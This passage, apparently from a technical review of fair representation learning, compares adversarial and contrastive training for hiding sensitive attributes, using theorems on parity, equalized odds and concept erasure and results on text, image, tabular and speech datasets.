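A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added only 2 points to the combined error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points and added 6.5 points of error, while the minimum possible error rose by only 0.4 points. Most of the added error at the highest weight therefore came from the training and was not required for parity.

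They also proved an upper limit on the difference between the groups' error rates. The limit is the sum of the noise in each group's labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Even when invariance brings the distance to zero, the limit cannot be smaller than the difference in base rates, which is 19.7 points on Adult. This is because the limit covers every classifier, including one that always predicts a low income, whose error rates equal the base rates. The measured difference in error rates was much smaller and barely changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight.

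### Which fairness measures each kind of invariance excludes

When base rates differ, no representation can satisfy every fairness measure. For predictions that are informative but imperfect, the possibilities are:

| | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Guaranteed | Impossible |
| Equalized odds | Impossible | Guaranteed |
| Equal opportunity | Possible | Guaranteed |
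| Calibration by group | Impossible | Impossible |

Parikh and colleagues derive the conflicts from known results about predictions. The one between parity and equalized odds follows from a single formula. If both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), the shares predicted positive differ by

r₀ − r₁ = (TPR − FPR) · (π₀ − π₁)

When two groups have different base rates but the same true-positive and false-positive rates, a classifier predicts the positive outcome equally often in both groups only if those two rates are equal, so that its predictions are unrelated to the outcome. For example, with base rates of 30% and 10%, a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the classifier predicts the positive outcome for 31% of the first group and 17% of the second.

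Equal opportunity can coexist with parity because it does not constrain the false-positive rates. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the classifier selects 24 from each. In the first group, it selects 24 of the 30 actual positives and nobody else. In the second, it selects 8 of the 10 actual positives and 16 of the other 90 people. The true-positive rate is 80% in both groups, but all the false positives are in the second.

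Calibrated scores average to the base rate in each group, so when base rates differ, they cannot have the same distribution in both groups, as marginal invariance requires. Under class-conditional invariance, the same score corresponds to different outcome probabilities in different groups. In the example with shares of 31% and 17%, 24 of 31 positive predictions are correct in one group (77%) and 8 of 17 in the other (47%). Parikh and colleagues add that a calibrated score can still produce equal error rates at a chosen threshold, because equal error rates are a weaker requirement than invariance of the whole representation.

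Class-conditional invariance also has the advantage of surviving a change in base rates. A group's overall distribution of vectors is a mixture:

p(z | a) = π_a · p(z | Y = 1, a) + (1 − π_a) · p(z | Y = 0, a)

If a disease becomes more common in one group but sick and healthy patients look the same as before, only π_a changes. The two distributions on the right stay aligned across groups if they were aligned before, but their mixture shifts. In the example where the classifier selects 24 people from each group, raising the second group's base rate from 10% to 20% would increase its share of positive predictions to 30% without changing its true-positive or false-positive rate. Resampling the classes in a dataset causes the same kind of shift.

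The protection fails if the people within a class change. Class-conditional invariance also makes the representation less useful when groups already differ within a class. Suppose sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease than sick patients in the other. Making the two groups' vectors indistinguishable gives some severe cases in one group the same vectors as milder cases in the other, so a doctor could no longer read severity from the representation in the same way for both groups.

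Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance despite these costs. One possible reason is that the labels may record biased past decisions, in which case *Provably Fair Representations* notes that a measure that ignores them, such as demographic parity, may be more suitable. Equalized odds measures errors against the recorded labels, so a classifier could satisfy it by reproducing those labels exactly, including their bias.

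### Conditional learning

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, designed a training method to avoid the error bound by aiming at class-conditional invariance. It uses two adversaries, one for people with a positive label and one for people with a negative label. The objective is

min over encoder and predictor, max over adversaries: B(Y) − λ · [B(A among Y = 0) + B(A among Y = 1)]

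B is the balanced error, the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates for whatever a network predicts. Madras and colleagues' adversary for equalized odds also receives the true label, but conditional learning changes the predictor's loss as well.

The bound on the two groups' errors disappears because class-conditional invariance permits a parity gap. Since TPR − FPR is at most 1, the formula for r₀ − r₁ shows that this gap under equalized odds cannot exceed the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect classifier would have.

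Removing a lower limit does not by itself make the errors small, which is why the predictor minimises balanced error. Under equalized odds, each group's error rate is a weighted average of the false-negative and false-positive rates:

e_a = π_a · FNR + (1 − π_a) · FPR

A group's error rate is a weighted average of its false-negative and false-positive rates, so it cannot exceed their sum, and a low balanced error keeps the error low in both groups. For example, if the false-negative rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 10% in both groups, the balanced error is 30%, while the error rate is 13% in the group with a base rate of 30% and 11% in the group with a base rate of 10%. Ordinary error gives weaker protection. Where only 10% of people are positive, a classifier that rejects everyone has an ordinary error of 10% but a balanced error of 100%.

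Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. On the balanced one, it was more accurate than existing methods for fair representations. On the imbalanced one, it was the only method that equalised the groups' error rates, but its accuracy was lower.

### Fairness for every later task

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a cleaned representation would make any classifier built on it fair, whatever the task. Few papers test this properly. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) observe in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that many recent evaluations test only on the training task, which favors encoders that keep only the features relevant to that task.

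Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that the general goal cannot be achieved. Their result for demographic parity concerns changes in the population. For any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, there is a pool of applicants in which everyone from one group gets a positive prediction and everyone from the other gets a negative one, which is a parity gap of 100 points. Real pools are seldom so extreme, but applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years, and a designer cannot know all these populations in advance.

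For equalized odds, the problem arises even in a fixed population. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of two outcomes, loan repayment and insurance claims, and both outcomes vary within each group. Suppose also that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both outcomes. A perfect repayment classifier is also a classifier of claims, probably a bad one, and the reverse is true as well. If d_R and d_C are the differences in base rates for repayment and claims, the earlier formula gives

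d_R = k · d_C and d_C = m · d_R

where k and m are each a true-positive rate minus a false-positive rate, and so lie between −1 and 1. If either difference is not zero, k · m must equal 1, which forces both to be 1 or both to be −1. The two outcomes are then identical or exact opposites. (Opposites, such as repayment and default, are an exception that the published theorem overlooks.) For any other pair, both outcomes must have equal base rates across the groups.

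The result is less discouraging for users who only want accurate predictions. They would use the perfect repayment classifier, and a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible classifier, including one built to discriminate.

This result also does not contradict the successful experiments. Lechner and colleagues explain that designers of fair representations usually have data from the population in which they measure fairness and, if they want equalized odds, labels for the task. Madras and colleagues' encoder reduced the average gap on ten new medical tasks, but those tasks involved the same set of patients, and a smaller average gap does not guarantee a smaller gap on each task.

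A cleaned representation can reveal group membership again when a user combines it with other data. Lechner and colleagues show that two features can each be harmless alone but reveal the group together. For instance, one feature could be a coin flip, and the other could match the coin for women and be its opposite for men. Neither feature alone gives any information about sex, but together they identify it every time.

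### Guarantees with a chosen level of confidence

Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, so one guarantee can cover every later task if the population stays the same. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. Earlier methods, including LAFTR, estimated the worst possible gap from the training data, and that estimate can be too low if the encoder has overfitted.

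The FRG method sets aside 10% of the training data. It trains an encoder on the rest, freezes it, and trains a separate adversary to predict the sensitive attribute. It then measures the adversary's parity gap on the held-out data and calculates a confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and does not try another encoder on the same data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

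Suppose ε is 8 points, δ is 10%, and the adversary predicts "group 0" for 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other, a measured gap of 5 points. With 500 people from each group, the upper end of the interval is about 10 points, so the encoder fails. It passes with 5,000 people from each group, because the upper end falls to about 6.6 points.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on census and health data, with δ at 10% and 20 training runs for each setting. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. LAFTR and FCRL, a method based on contrastive estimates of information, could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Conditional learning failed in the same way, though it is not designed for parity. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% figure precisely, because a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still have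 about a one-in-five chance of failing at most twice.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The data must be independent draws from the population where people will use the encoder, so Lechner and colleagues' objection about changing populations still applies. The sample must be large enough for the t-test behind the confidence interval to be valid. The adversary must be the best possible one, which FRG only approximates with a trained network. If a later user finds a pattern that this network missed, the parity gap can exceed ε.

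Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, avoid the assumption about the adversary by limiting the kinds of classifier that their guarantee covers. They measure dependence between the representation and the attribute with distance covariance, a statistic that is zero only when the two are independent. For two groups with population shares p and 1 − p, the difference in average scores is at most

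M / (2p(1 − p)) × distance covariance

M measures how sharply the classifier's score can change as the representation changes. It matters because a sudden cut-off can turn a tiny difference in the representation into a large difference in the output. If every woman's vector is 0.001 higher than every man's on one coordinate, a threshold between them separates the sexes perfectly, while a smooth score would hardly differ. The formula covers smooth scores, and yes-or-no decisions need an additional error term. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. At the same measured dependence, the difference could be 2.8 times as large for a group that makes up 10% of the population as for a group that makes up half.

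### How much information can survive perfect erasure

Concept erasure edits finished representations so that a chosen attribute is no longer predictable from them, usually without a particular later task in mind. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on the information that can remain. If X is the original representation, Z the edited one and I(Z; A) = 0, then

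I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known. Suppose X has four equally common values: a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon. Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits, and gender accounts for 1 of them, so at most 1 bit can remain after gender is removed. A representation reaches this limit if it gives both nurses one vector and both surgeons another.

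Giving the female nurse and the male surgeon one vector and the other two people another does the same. By the formula, this keeps just as much information, but it makes occupation impossible to predict. The limit therefore covers only how much information survives and doesn't guarantee that the information is useful for any task.

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible representations and no overlap between the groups' original vectors. The erasure method built on it also needs each group's distribution, which in practice must be estimated from samples. On word embeddings, the method hid gender much better than competing methods and kept about as much other information as the non-linear ones did.

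According to the paper, the limit is out of reach unless the groups' distributions are the same up to a relabelling of the inputs. A map that assigns some vectors at random can in fact reach it. (Ordinary networks are deterministic, and a separate theorem implies that they usually keep information about the attribute.) Suppose half the women are nurses but only 10% of the men, with equal numbers of men and women. Three vectors are enough:

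| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | 50% (all surgeons) | 50% (all surgeons) |
| Vector 2 | 40% (all nurses) | 40% (all surgeons) |
| Vector 3 | 10% (all nurses) | 10% (all nurses) |

The vectors contain no information about gender, and they keep 0.73 bits, the most that the limit allows. But vector 2 represents both female nurses and male surgeons. A classifier that labels it "surgeon" is wrong about 40% of the women and none of the men, and labeling it "nurse" reverses those error rates. Either way, the two error rates sum to 40 percentage points, the minimum that base rates of 50% and 10% allow.

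## Experiments that compare adversarial and contrastive training directly

The theorems apply equally to both approaches, so only experiments can show which comes closer to invariance or to equal error rates. A few papers train both kinds of model on the same data. Nearly all introduce a contrastive method and use adversarial training as a baseline, and the results depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned that baseline.

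### Four datasets, ten runs each

In 2021 Shen and colleagues compared their contrastive loss, which subtracts an attribute term from a class term, with Han and colleagues' three diverse adversaries. They used Moji, Bias in Bios and two other datasets. One contained 45,000 English tweets labelled for hate speech, with the author's age (over 29 or not) as the sensitive attribute. The other was imSitu, about 17,000 photographs of people in 12 kinds of activity, with gender as the sensitive attribute. A fixed pretrained network turned each text or image into a vector, and they trained a two-layer encoder and a classifier on top.

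In the table, the gap is the root mean square of the per-class gaps in true-positive rate, and leakage is the accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder's output. Training times are relative to ordinary training.

| | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Leakage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji, ordinary | 72.1% | 40.2 | 85.8% | 1.0 |
| Moji, adversarial | 74.5% | 30.6 | 82.0% | 6.5 |
| Moji, contrastive | 75.8% | 13.9 | 55.8% | 1.5 |
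| Hate speech, ordinary | 85.0% | 18.0 | 62.7% | 1.0 |
| Hate speech, adversarial | 84.0% | 17.3 | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| Hate speech, contrastive | 83.6% | 13.5 | 52.8% | 1.9 |
| Bias in Bios, ordinary | 82.2% | 16.7 | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| Bias in Bios, adversarial | 79.7% | 16.8 | 71.4% | 2.8 |
| Bias in Bios, contrastive | 81.7% | 16.8 | 75.2% | 0.9 |
| imSitu, ordinary | 59.0% | 11.8 | 72.8% | 1.0 |
| imSitu, adversarial | 58.4% | 10.6 | 67.3% | 4.5 |
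| imSitu, contrastive | 57.1% | 10.4 | 64.4% | 0.9 |

The contrastive loss did much better than adversarial training on Moji and left a smaller gap between groups on hate speech. On imSitu, the two methods narrowed the gap by about the same amount, but the contrastive model lost more accuracy. On the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, both methods removed a lot of information about gender, but neither narrowed the gap.

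Shen and colleagues also combined these measures into a single score, in which accuracy counts for half and the gap and leakage for a quarter each. On Bias in Bios, the score rose from 0.76 for ordinary training to 0.92 for adversarial and 0.93 for contrastive training. All of that improvement came from lower leakage. The score alone does not show that the gap between men's and women's chances of a correct prediction stayed the same.

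A two-stage version of the contrastive method, which trains the encoder on the contrastive terms alone and then fits the classifier, narrowed the gap on Bias in Bios to 7.4 points, but its accuracy was only 56.6%.

### Training time

Adversarial training took three to five times as long as contrastive training on every dataset. The contrastive loss adds no parameters, while each adversary is an additional network that has to be trained. In the follow-up paper, Shen and colleagues trained the adversaries for up to 100 passes through the data after each pass for the encoder.

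The relative differences in training time would probably be smaller for larger models. The encoder had only two layers, so the three small adversaries made up much of the computation. They would add proportionally less to the time needed to train a large language model end to end. The times also depend on when each run stopped improving, which is why the contrastive method could finish sooner than ordinary training on two datasets.

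### Why removing dialect raises accuracy on Moji

Both methods made the model more accurate on Moji and less accurate on the other three datasets. Moji differs because it was deliberately built so that dialect predicts sentiment 80% of the time in the training tweets but not at all in the test tweets.

Suppose the words of a tweet are enough to predict its sentiment correctly 75% of the time in either dialect. A model uses the words for two thirds of the tweets and, for the rest, labels tweets in African American English happy and those in Standard American English sad. It would be right 77% of the time on test data skewed like the training data, and 67% of the time on a balanced test set. A model that ignored dialect would score 75% on both, so removing dialect lowers accuracy by 2 points on the skewed data and raises it by 8 on the balanced set. Removing dialect also closes a large gap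 between the dialects, because the first model correctly labels 83% of happy tweets in African American English but only 50% of those in Standard American English.

A balanced test set is a reasonable way to check whether a model relies on dialect, but it cannot show how much accuracy an organisation would lose by removing dialect information if its users resemble the training data. On the hate-speech tweets, which have the same distribution in training and testing, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.0 point and contrastive training by 1.5 points.

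The mismatch may also make leakage on Moji look lower than it is. Shen and colleagues fitted the probe to the training tweets and scored it on the test tweets. If a representation contained only sentiment, the probe would learn to label happy tweets as African American English, which is right 80% of the time in training but 50% of the time in testing. A probe that relies on sentiment can miss some of the remaining dialect information, so leakage of 55.8% does not prove that dialect has almost disappeared. This problem could be worse for the contrastive loss than for the adversaries, because the contrastive loss makes sentiment especially prominent in the representation.

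### Nurses and surgeons

In Shen and colleagues' test with two occupations instead of 28, the adversaries narrowed the gap about half as much as the contrastive loss did.

| | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6% | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| Adversarial | 96.4% | 10.4 | 90.0% |
| Contrastive | 94.6% | 4.9 | 85.6% |

Which method is better here depends on how much accuracy a user will give up. The adversaries lower accuracy by 0.2 points and the contrastive loss lowers it by 2.0. A user who can accept a loss of at most one point would have to choose the adversarial model, while one who values a one-point reduction in the gap as much as a point of accuracy would choose the contrastive model.

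The leakage figures are close to the minimum for an accurate model. According to the gender counts in the 2022 paper, 91% of the nurses in the training data are women and 85% of the surgeons are men, so guessing gender from occupation alone is correct 88% of the time. A probe could do much worse only if the representation mixed up nurses and surgeons. The same calculation for all 28 occupations gives 63%, so the 71% and 75% leakage in the main experiment was also not far above what the task requires.

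### The adversaries do better in a second comparison

In 2022 Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Moji and Bias in Bios, with five runs per method. They replaced the linear probe with a neural network and changed how they chose each method's settings. In 2021 they had looked for the best accuracy a method could achieve and then for the smallest gap near that accuracy. In 2022 they chose the settings with the smallest straight-line distance to 100% accuracy and a gap of zero.

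The new comparison included methods that do not try to hide the attribute. FairBatch changes how often training draws examples from each group. EO-GLB penalises differences between the groups' training losses. Gate gives the model the author's dialect or gender as an extra input and balances the training data so that the model does not use it as a shortcut. The comparison also included INLP, which does hide the attribute, by editing the representations after the model has been trained. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to find the attribute and removes the direction that the classifier uses.

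| | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios gap | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial | 75.6% | 9.6 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive (demographic parity) | 75.8% | 11.9 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive (equal opportunity) | 74.1% | 15.9 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 14.8 | 84.9% |
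| FairBatch | 75.1% | 9.4 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| EO-GLB | 75.2% | 9.9 | 85.7% | 81.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Gate | 76.2% | 9.9 | 100% | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100% |

Adversarial training now left a smaller gap than either contrastive loss on both datasets. On Moji, its gap fell from 30.6 points in the 2021 paper to 9.6, while the gap for the original contrastive loss fell only from 13.9 to 11.9. On Bias in Bios, adversarial training reduced the gap by more than a third, whereas in 2021 it had not reduced it at all.

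The new selection rule cannot be the whole explanation. A rule that puts more weight on fairness should reduce accuracy somewhat, but the adversarial models became more accurate, by 1.1 points on Moji and 2.2 on Bias in Bios. They were probably undertrained or badly tuned the first time. The same method had a gap of 8.4 points on Moji in Han and colleagues' own experiment, which supports this. INLP's gap shrank just as abruptly, from 36.8 to 14.4 points. Rivalry cannot explain the weak 2021 figures either, because Han, Baldwin and Cohn, who designed the adversarial method, co-wrote both comparisons. In the 2021 paper, they and their colleagues wrote that fairness research "desperately needed" a standard way of choosing settings.

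The contrastive loss still hid the attribute better than adversarial training when the probe was a neural network. Its leakage was 25 points lower on Moji and 12 points lower on Bias in Bios. Its results also varied less between runs. On Moji, the standard deviation of leakage was 6 points for adversarial training and 0.9 for the demographic-parity version of the contrastive loss.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes more thoroughly by adding pairs of occupations with strong gender skews until they had eight. Judged by distance from perfect accuracy and fairness, the contrastive losses were among the best methods with two occupations, about average with four or six, and the worst with eight. The equal-opportunity version, which had done worse on Moji, beat the demographic-parity version with four or more classes. Someone who has many classes and wants equal true-positive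 rates therefore has little reason to prefer these contrastive losses to an adversary.

### Hiding an attribute does not equalise errors

Gate's results are the clearest evidence that the two aims are separate. A probe can always recover the attribute from Gate's representation, because the attribute is an input to the model. Yet Gate was the most accurate method on both datasets and had one of the smallest gaps. Information about a writer's dialect can help a model interpret the writer's words correctly, as long as training does not also cause the model to associate the dialect with a mood.

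The demographic-parity contrastive loss had the opposite result on Bias in Bios. It hid gender better than any other method but had the largest gap, slightly larger than that of ordinary training.

Across all the methods, Shen and colleagues found a correlation between hiding the attribute and equal treatment of 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bias in Bios. If methods that hide more also treated groups more equally, both correlations should be clearly positive. Shen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 samples from each of five families of methods. The estimates are imprecise despite the many samples, because all the information comes from eight methods. They also depend on how the methods are weighted. A plain correlation of the eight averages in the table is about 0.1 on Moji and −0.6 on Bias in Bios, which also doesn't support the assumption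 that better hiding leads to more equal treatment.

The theory predicts this when base rates differ. Among the nurses and surgeons, about 90% of the women and 13% of the men are nurses, so under marginal invariance the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 77 percentage points. Class-conditional invariance would equalise the true-positive rates but leave gender easy to guess from the occupation. On Moji's balanced test set the base rates are equal, so the two aims are compatible. Even so, FairBatch had the smallest gap there, with slightly higher leakage than ordinary training.

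The correlation does not show whether a single method becomes fairer as it removes more sensitive information, because the comparison includes each method at only one setting. It does mean that researchers have to measure both removal and fairness. *KINDER*, which uses the same two datasets, reports the gap for the worst class as well as the root mean square. The worst-class gap guards against a second way of missing unfairness, since an average over 28 occupations can hide a very large gap in one of them.

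### Faces

For images, Park and colleagues compared FSCL+ with two adversarial baselines on CelebA. One uses plain gradient reversal. The other, LNL ("Learning Not to Learn"), adds a term that lowers the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. All the models have the same encoder architecture, and the figures are averages of three runs. Each cell gives the equalized-odds gap in points, followed by accuracy.

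| Trait and sensitive attribute | Ordinary | Gradient reversal | LNL | FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 27.8 (79.6%) | 24.9 (77.2%) | 21.8 (79.9%) | 6.5 (79.1%) |
| Attractive, age | 16.8 (79.8%) | 14.7 (74.6%) | 13.7 (74.3%) | 12.4 (79.1%) |
| Big nose, sex | 17.6 (84.0%) | 14.0 (82.5%) | 10.7 (82.3%) | 4.7 (82.9%) |
| Big nose, age | 14.7 (84.5%) | 10.0 (83.3%) | 6.8 (82.3%) | 4.8 (84.1%) |
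| Bags under eyes, sex | 15.0 (83.9%) | 6.7 (81.9%) | 5.0 (81.6%) | 3.0 (83.4%) |
| Bags under eyes, age | 12.7 (83.8%) | 5.9 (82.3%) | 3.3 (80.3%) | 1.6 (83.5%) |

FSCL+ had the smallest gap in all six comparisons and in three more that combined several traits or attributes. It was also usually more accurate than the adversarial models. The advantage ranged from very large, for attractiveness and sex, to about one or two points. This is the best evidence for a contrastive method, because it covers many tasks, the adversaries clearly work, and the test images have the same skew as the training images. But the comparison again includes only one setting per method, and Park and colleagues did not measure leakage with a probe.

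The contrastive method also needed fewer sex labels. On attractiveness, its gap was 18.8 points with 5% of the labels, compared with 21.0 points for a supervised contrastive loss with a gradient-reversal adversary that used all of them.

In another test, neither method used the trait labels to train the encoder. For attractiveness, an adapted version of FSCL had a gap of 14.8 points at 74.6% accuracy, while a standard contrastive method with gradient reversal had a gap of 21.9 points at 72.3%. For big noses, the adapted FSCL also had the smaller gap (6.1 points against 13.7), but it was 1.5 points less accurate.

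Combining the two approaches did not help much. Adding an adversary to the ordinary supervised contrastive loss reduced its gap on attractiveness from 30.5 to 21.0 points, but also lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Adding one to FSCL+ increased the gap from 6.5 to 9.0 points. When Park and colleagues instead added the adversary in the second stage of training and let the encoder change again, the gap of FSCL+ rose to 20.5 points. They suspect that the second stage overwrote the representation from the first. Speech researchers have continued to combine the approaches. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), for example, adds adversarial training to a contrastive model for recognising speakers.

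### Coloured digits

Hong and Yang compared their contrastive method, BiasCon, with an adversarial method, LNL. On the hardest version of Biased-MNIST, LNL was 18.2% accurate and BiasCon was 94.5% accurate. On the five easier versions, LNL did worse than ordinary training. For example, with a 99% link between background colour and digit, ordinary training reached 90.8%, LNL 86.0% and BiasCon 97.7%.

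Much of this difference comes from the two methods' goals. When the digit determines the colour 99.9% of the time, an adversary can predict the colour from any representation that reveals the digit. An encoder that has to defeat this adversary on all the training images must therefore hide the digit too. BiasCon compares images of the same digit on different backgrounds, so it can remove colour within each class without removing the digit. An adversary that also receives the true label, such as Zhang and colleagues' or the pair used in conditional learning, does not penalise the encoder for revealing the digit. Comparing BiasCon with this kind of adversary would be much fairer, but Hong and Yang, Park and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all left it out of their experiments.

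On photographs, LNL barely differed from ordinary training. For blond hair on CelebA, it raised average accuracy only from 79.0% to 80.1%, compared with 90.0% for BiasCon and 90.9% for a simpler method with a separate final layer for each group. For recognising a person's sex on UTKFace, in data skewed by race, ordinary training scored 87.4%, LNL 87.3% and BiasCon 90.3%. In Park and colleagues' six tests, however, LNL cut the equalized-odds gap by between a fifth and three quarters. The tasks and measures differ, but a comparison with a baseline that has almost no effect is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

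Barbano and colleagues compared FairKL with LNL only on the coloured digits, and took LNL's figures from Hong and Yang instead of rerunning it. On the hardest version, FairKL scored 90.5% and LNL scored 18.2%, but BiasCon scored only 15.1% without its oversampling and colour changes. Whether a contrastive loss beats the adversarial baseline can therefore depend on the training set-up.

### Tables of personal data

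*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) compares a contrastive method with an adversarial baseline, adversarial forgetting, on tabular data. The contrastive method pairs each member of the privileged group who has a favourable outcome, such as a high-earning man, with someone from the other group with the same outcome, such as a high-earning woman. Everyone else gets a partner of the same class and the same group. Adversarial forgetting trains a network to discard parts of the representation that reveal the sensitive attribute.

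The table gives the average accuracy and the largest demographic parity gap across five runs. The sensitive attribute is gender in Adult and age in German Credit and Heritage Health. German Credit contains the banking records of 1,000 people, and Heritage Health contains the medical records of about 50,000 patients.

| | Adult | German Credit | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5%, gap 18.6 | 78.5%, gap 31.3 | 84.6%, gap 64.7 |
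| Adversarial forgetting | 84.1%, gap 16.4 | 68.0%, gap 9.6 | 81.7%, gap 57.3 |
| FairContrast | 84.4%, gap 2.6 | 78.0%, gap 1.0 | 84.3%, gap 41.4 |

FairContrast did best on both measures on all three datasets, but Tayebi and colleagues did not test for leakage. Demographic parity is also an odd measure for this method, which mixes the groups only among people with a favourable outcome and so is designed for equal opportunity.

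The Adult result rules out equalized odds. Men's and women's base rates differ by about 20 points, so under equalized odds, a parity gap of 2.6 points would require the true-positive rate to exceed the false-positive rate by only about 13 points. Such a classifier could be at most 79% accurate, but the model reached 84.4%, so it must have treated men and women with the same true income differently. The paper does not report how large that difference was.

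Their theoretical explanation does not support the method either. They conclude that the pairing suppresses information about the attribute within each class. But that information has a plus sign in their formula for what the loss maximises, because pairing people from the same group rewards an encoder for representing the group.

The adversarial baseline on Adult also looks weak compared with other work. Zhao and Gordon's adversary, at a moderate weight, had a parity gap of 3.2 points at 83.4% accuracy. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which proposes a penalty that is neither adversarial nor contrastive, reports an adversarial baseline with a gap of 16.3 points (standard deviation 7.5) at 81.6% accuracy. These studies prepared the data differently and used different networks, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, the parity gaps of the best and worst of these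 adversaries differ by about 13 points, nearly as much as the 14-point difference between FairContrast and its adversarial baseline.

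## Experiments that vary the penalty or add simpler methods

Most of the direct comparisons use only one penalty weight per method, and another weight could have changed the ranking. Other experiments train the same model with several penalty weights, or compare these methods with simpler ways to narrow a fairness gap, such as a separate decision threshold for each group.

### Trade-off curves and Pareto frontiers

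Researchers draw a trade-off curve by training a model at each of several penalty weights and plotting each model's accuracy against its fairness gap. Raising the weight usually shrinks the gap and lowers accuracy.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes the standard way to compare models on fairness and accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy that no other model dominates.

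In Shen and colleagues' test on nurses and surgeons, the adversarial model was more accurate (96.4% against 94.6%), but the contrastive model had a smaller gap (4.9 points against 10.4). These results don't show which method would do better if the adversary were stronger. A stronger adversary might reach 95% accuracy with a gap of 4.5 points, which would beat the contrastive model on both measures, or 93% with a gap of 5, which would be worse on both.

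Any serious method should also beat a trivial one, which applies an ordinary model to a random share of people and gives everyone else the same prediction. On Adult, always predicting a low income is right about 75% of the time and leaves no parity gap. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary model was 84.3% accurate with a gap of 18.9 points. Mixing it with the constant prediction to shrink the gap to 3.2 points would lower accuracy to about 77%, whereas their adversarially trained model had the same gap and was 83.4% accurate.

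### Three adversaries on speaker embeddings

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* tests how much verification accuracy falls as adversaries get stronger. The encoder learns from 8,967 English speakers in Mozilla's Common Voice collection. Its contrastive loss treats two altered excerpts of one recording as a positive pair and uses no demographic labels. Three adversaries, which share one weight, are trained to predict gender, age group and accent.

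The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the real speaker. Guessing gives 50%. The last four columns show how accurately new probes identified each attribute.

| Weight | Equal error rate | Gender, linear probe | Gender, neural network | Age, neural network | Accent, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
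| 0.2 | 23.8% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 40.9% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 47.5% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 85.4% | 77.7% | 46.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 47.5% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 40.1% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

Verification got much worse, and only gender became harder to predict. The neural-network probes predicted age and accent as well at the highest weight as at the lowest.

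The gender figures for the two lowest weights are unreliable. They exactly match the paper's validation and test figures for the model without adversaries, including the confidence intervals, which looks like a copying error. The paper's text also gives an equal error rate of 20.2% at the low end, but its table gives 23.8%.

The results at higher weights are also hard to interpret because 80% of the speakers are men. A probe that always guessed "man" would be 80% accurate, but the researchers used losses that correct for unequal group sizes, so a probe can score below 80% and still detect some gender information. For example, a probe that correctly classifies 67% of men and 67% of women does better than chance.

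A second dataset, with voice commands from 1,024 speakers, gives a cleaner picture because the results include a proper starting point. Without adversaries, the equal error rate was 33.0% and a linear probe identified gender 81.7% of the time. At a weight of 0.2 these figures were 41.7% and 61.8%, and at a weight of 5 they were 46.4% and 53.2%. Nearly all the gender information that a linear probe could find had gone, but so had most of the system's ability to recognise speakers. (The neural-network probe scored exactly 53.4% at every weight, so it had probably learned to give everyone the same answer.)

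Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a person's sex helps identify their voice. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 35% of impostors of the same sex as the real speaker and none of the opposite sex. If 80% of speakers are men, 32% of random pairs of strangers differ in sex, so the system accepts 24% of impostors overall. Without information about sex, opposite-sex impostors would be as hard to reject as same-sex ones, and the overall rate would rise to 35% at the same threshold.

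### Lower costs for images and text

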